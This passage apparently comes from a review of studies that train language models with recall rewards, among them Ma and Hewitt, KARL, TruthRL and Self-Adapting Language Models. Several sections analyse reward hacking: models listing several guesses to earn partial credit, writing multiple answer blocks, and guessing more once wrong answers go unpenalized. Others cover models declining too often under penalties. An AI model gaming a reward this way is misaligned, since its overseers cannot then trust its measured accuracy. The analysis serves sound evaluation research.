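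Sharpening on individual questions cannot explain these gains, because a majority vote over 32 of the original model's answers barely improved accuracy. Yang and colleagues report no control run with random rewards. However, random rewards mostly failed outside the Qwen family in the math experiments, whereas here Llama and OLMo gained about as much as Qwen.

The same judge supplied the reward and the test score, so people checked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge had accepted none of the 80 wrong answers in this sample, but it had rejected 11 of the 56 right answers from before training and 5 of the 64 from after. Accuracy in the sample rose by 14 points by the judge's count and by 8 points by the human count. The sample is too small for precise figures, but part of the measured gain probably came from answers becoming easier to match to the key.

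#### Facts that never appeared in 128 attempts

To find out which facts training had recovered, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each test question from the original model. They then looked at the questions where that model's most likely answer was wrong. The trained model got about 52% of these questions right when the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, and still got 6–13% right when it had never appeared.

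The original model may still have been able to recall those last facts. An answer with a 0.5% chance per attempt is missing from 128 samples about 53% of the time. The judge may also have rejected some correct answers because of their form. With 256 attempts per question, the original model nearly matched the trained one, which also suggests that training made facts the model had already stored easier to recall.

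The most useful training questions were those the model never answered correctly in 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. Training on an equal number of questions that the model usually answered correctly produced only 31%. During training, the model sampled five answers to each question in each of eight passes, 40 in all, so if each sample had a 0.5% chance of being correct, about 18% of such questions would get at least one correct answer. Rewarding that answer then made it more likely in later passes.

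### Half credit for an answer somewhere in the reply

In a second favourable study, the model could reason before it answered. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA. An exact match with the answer key earned 1, and a reply that contained the right answer among other words earned 0.5. A reply without the required answer tags lost 0.1.

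They scored the trained model by exact match and by a looser measure. For the looser measure, GPT-5-mini extracts one answer from the model's reply, and a program checks whether the extracted text contains the correct answer.

| Test questions | Exact match | Extracted answer |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% → 17.0% | 25.5% → 27.6% |
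| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 27.1 points and the looser score by 9.9, so most of the exact-match gain came from shorter replies. The looser score, which is the better measure of recall, rose by a small but statistically significant amount on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Its gain on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. Unlike Yang and colleagues, Ma and Hewitt do not report removing test questions about facts in the training set, so some of the transfer may come from shared facts.

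#### When a list of guesses pays

The half credit creates an incentive to list guesses. If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being correct, giving it alone earns 0.30 on average. A list of ten guesses with a 70% chance of containing the answer earns 0.35. A list earns more whenever its chance of containing the answer is more than twice the best guess's chance of being correct, which is possible only when the best guess has less than a 50% chance.

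Ma and Hewitt write that a recall measure "could be gamed by models generating many guesses", so in their test GPT-5-mini extracts one answer before scoring. But they did not add this step to the training reward, where a list of guesses still earned half credit.

The results suggest that listing did not become common on TriviaQA, since 63.6% of replies matched the key exactly. They do not rule it out on harder questions such as those in Natural Questions, where only 18.2% of replies were exact matches and the extraction step would hide any lists among the rest. Comparing how many replies contain the right answer before and after extraction would check this directly.

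Training might not find the trick, because the model would have to jump from one guess to a long list, and the short lists in between earn less than a single guess. If the second guess has a 15% chance of being right, for example, adding it lowers the expected reward from 0.30 to 0.225. Extracting a single answer during training as well would remove the incentive, but it would require a model call for each reply.

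#### Whether the reasoning improved

The trained model's reasoning on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and it often reached the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model reasoned its way to "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model immediately named Rudyard Kipling. Accuracy on the MATH problems also rose, from 80.9% to 83.9%. Better access to trivia is unlikely to have caused that gain, so the training must have changed more than recall.

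Training could instead reward a model for recalling true facts as it reasons. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) tested this idea without training, by keeping only the reasoning that recalled explicit facts. This raised accuracy by about two points on one set of questions and one and a half on another. False facts in the reasoning made a correct final answer less likely, so using such a reward would require checking whether the recalled facts were true.

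### More right answers and more wrong ones

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that declining is never the best response when a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, because any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected reward. A recall reward can therefore raise accuracy by making the model guess more often.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by training two models on Natural Questions. The table shows results on held-out questions. The second reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.

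| Model and reward | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama, points for right answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Llama, wrong answers cost a point | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen, points for right answers only | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
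| Qwen, wrong answers cost a point | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |

When Qwen was rewarded only for right answers, the share of questions it answered correctly rose by 14 percentage points, but the share it answered incorrectly rose by 18.5. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 34% to 37%. Recall may have improved somewhat more than this suggests, because Qwen attempted harder questions after training. Llama's gain is much better evidence of improved recall, because Llama had rarely declined to answer before training, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 41% to 56%. Llama also improved from 55.8% to 66.0% on biomedical questions that were not part of its training.

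If a right answer gains a point, a wrong answer loses one and abstaining scores zero, answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this reward. Tested on four sets of questions without supplying documents, it cut Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5% and left its right answers almost unchanged, from 32.1% to 31.0%. Rewarding right answers without penalizing wrong ones raised both, to 63.3% wrong and 36.7% right.

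Gao and colleagues explain that penalizing wrong answers can make a model decline too often because, early in training, many groups of sampled answers contain only mistakes and refusals. In those groups, refusing always receives a positive advantage. KARL rewards refusing only when no answer in the group is right, and its first stage applies no penalty to part of the data. Llama trained this way made far fewer errors than before training, but its share of right answers rose by only 4 points, compared with 17.6 when wrong answers weren't penalized.

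### Teaching facts the model does not have

Few experiments reward a model for recalling a fixed set of new facts and then test what else it can do with them. Hou, An and colleagues (2026) ran the closest one in *From Memorization to Absorption*. They collected 776 documents whose contents were new to Qwen3-4B, trained the model on questions about them, and tested it without the documents.

The test had three levels of questions. One sample document describes a marine biologist who was born in 1962 and became director of an institute in 2008. A single-fact question asks for his nationality, and a harder one asks for both his nationality and his profession. An inference question asks how old he was when he became director, which requires recalling both dates and subtracting.

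Hou and colleagues gave a model 0.5 for the right format, up to 0.5 for word overlap with a reference answer, and 1 if the answer contained a keyword. The model sometimes wrote several answer blocks, which they describe as reward hacking, so they subtracted 0.25 for more than one block. The model can still list guesses inside a single block. This loses at most 0.5 in word overlap, so it increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of including the keyword by more than 50 percentage points.

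| Training | Single facts | Several facts | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| None, with the document in the prompt | 76.5% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Self-Tuning, a supervised method | 54.5% | 11.4% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Golden-GRPO | 52.5% | 21.2% | 31.7% |

Ordinary GRPO taught the model nothing about the documents, because the model almost never produced a fact it didn't know by chance. Its answers could still differ in format and word overlap, so some could earn higher rewards than others even when none were correct.

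Golden-GRPO, the researchers' own method, adds the correct answer to each group of eight sampled answers. It raises the probability of the correct answer in proportion to that answer's advantage, which shrinks as the model's own answers improve. The model is therefore partly learning to reproduce correct answers it is given, as in supervised training, so the recall reward alone does not account for the result.

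Even perfect recall of the anchor facts might not have improved the answers. Self-Tuning and Golden-GRPO scored about the same on single facts, but Golden-GRPO scored more than four times as high on inference, close to the score with the document in the prompt. Supervised training on Golden-GRPO's questions reached only 9.3% on inference, so the questions alone do not explain Golden-GRPO's advantage. Part of it may come from an instruction in the prompt to recall relevant facts before answering.

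All these questions concern the training documents, so the experiment shows that the model learned the facts in them and could use them, but not that it became more accurate on other facts. The reward also does not depend on the facts being true. In a second experiment, Hou and colleagues replaced real facts with invented ones, such as a false developer for the game *Resident Evil Village*. After Golden-GRPO training, the model gave the invented answer to 54.6% of the single-fact questions.

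### Facts that fine-tuning makes inaccessible

Fine-tuning can also hide facts that a model had been able to state. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions. Its exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. Its accuracy barely changed on some TriviaQA questions that they converted to multiple choice, so the model could still recognise many answers that it no longer gave.

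They then examined 300 questions that the original model had answered correctly but the fine-tuned model had not. In 77.3% of cases, the problem was the format or length of the reply. Putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the 300 answers. A fall in the exact-match score is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost facts. Similarly, the rise in Ma and Hewitt's study mostly reflected shorter replies.

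The proposed remedy, recall-anchored distillation, adds 10,000 unlabelled passages of general text to the medical training. At each word, a penalty keeps the model's predicted probabilities close to those of the original model, which the program obtains by switching the LoRA adapter off. Despite its name, the method does not reward anchor facts.

This raised Llama's TriviaQA score to 51.6%, recovering about a third of the loss. Ordinary training on the same passages instead lowered the score further, to 32.9%, so training on general text was not enough. Qwen2.5-7B barely benefited, with its score rising from 23.3% to 23.7%, compared with 33.0% before the medical training.

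### Rewarding notes by what the model then remembers

A recall reward can also train a model to write its own fine-tuning data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B a passage and had it list the passage's implications, which they call a self-edit. They fine-tuned a LoRA adapter on the self-edit, then asked the updated model questions about the passage without including the passage in the prompt. The reward for the self-edit was the updated model's accuracy on these questions.

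In each of two rounds, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The researchers kept the best one for each passage and trained the model to write more like it. Testing each self-edit required fine-tuning a model and then questioning it, so one round took about six hours on two high-end GPUs.

On new passages, accuracy was 32.7% without an update, 33.5% after training on the passage alone, and 39.7% with self-edits the model wrote before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% with notes written by GPT-4.1. When the model learned 200 passages together, accuracy was 43.8%. The improvement on new passages shows that the model had learned to write more useful notes, not just memorised the training passages.

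Much of the improvement may come from length. Asking the original model for a "long list" of implications gave 49.3%, more than reinforcement learning had achieved with the standard prompt. Reinforcement learning added only 2.5 points with the long-list prompt, compared with 6.2 points with a prompt that asked for rewritten versions of the passage. The reward also shares a weakness with other coverage rewards, since a false implication is penalized only if it affects the answer to one of the questions.

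The reward does not prevent the model from forgetting older knowledge either. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell, though it did not collapse. They suggest changing the reward to penalise drops in performance on earlier tasks. *STABLE* (2025), a later method that builds on theirs, checks each update for forgetting and rejects or scales down those that cause too much.
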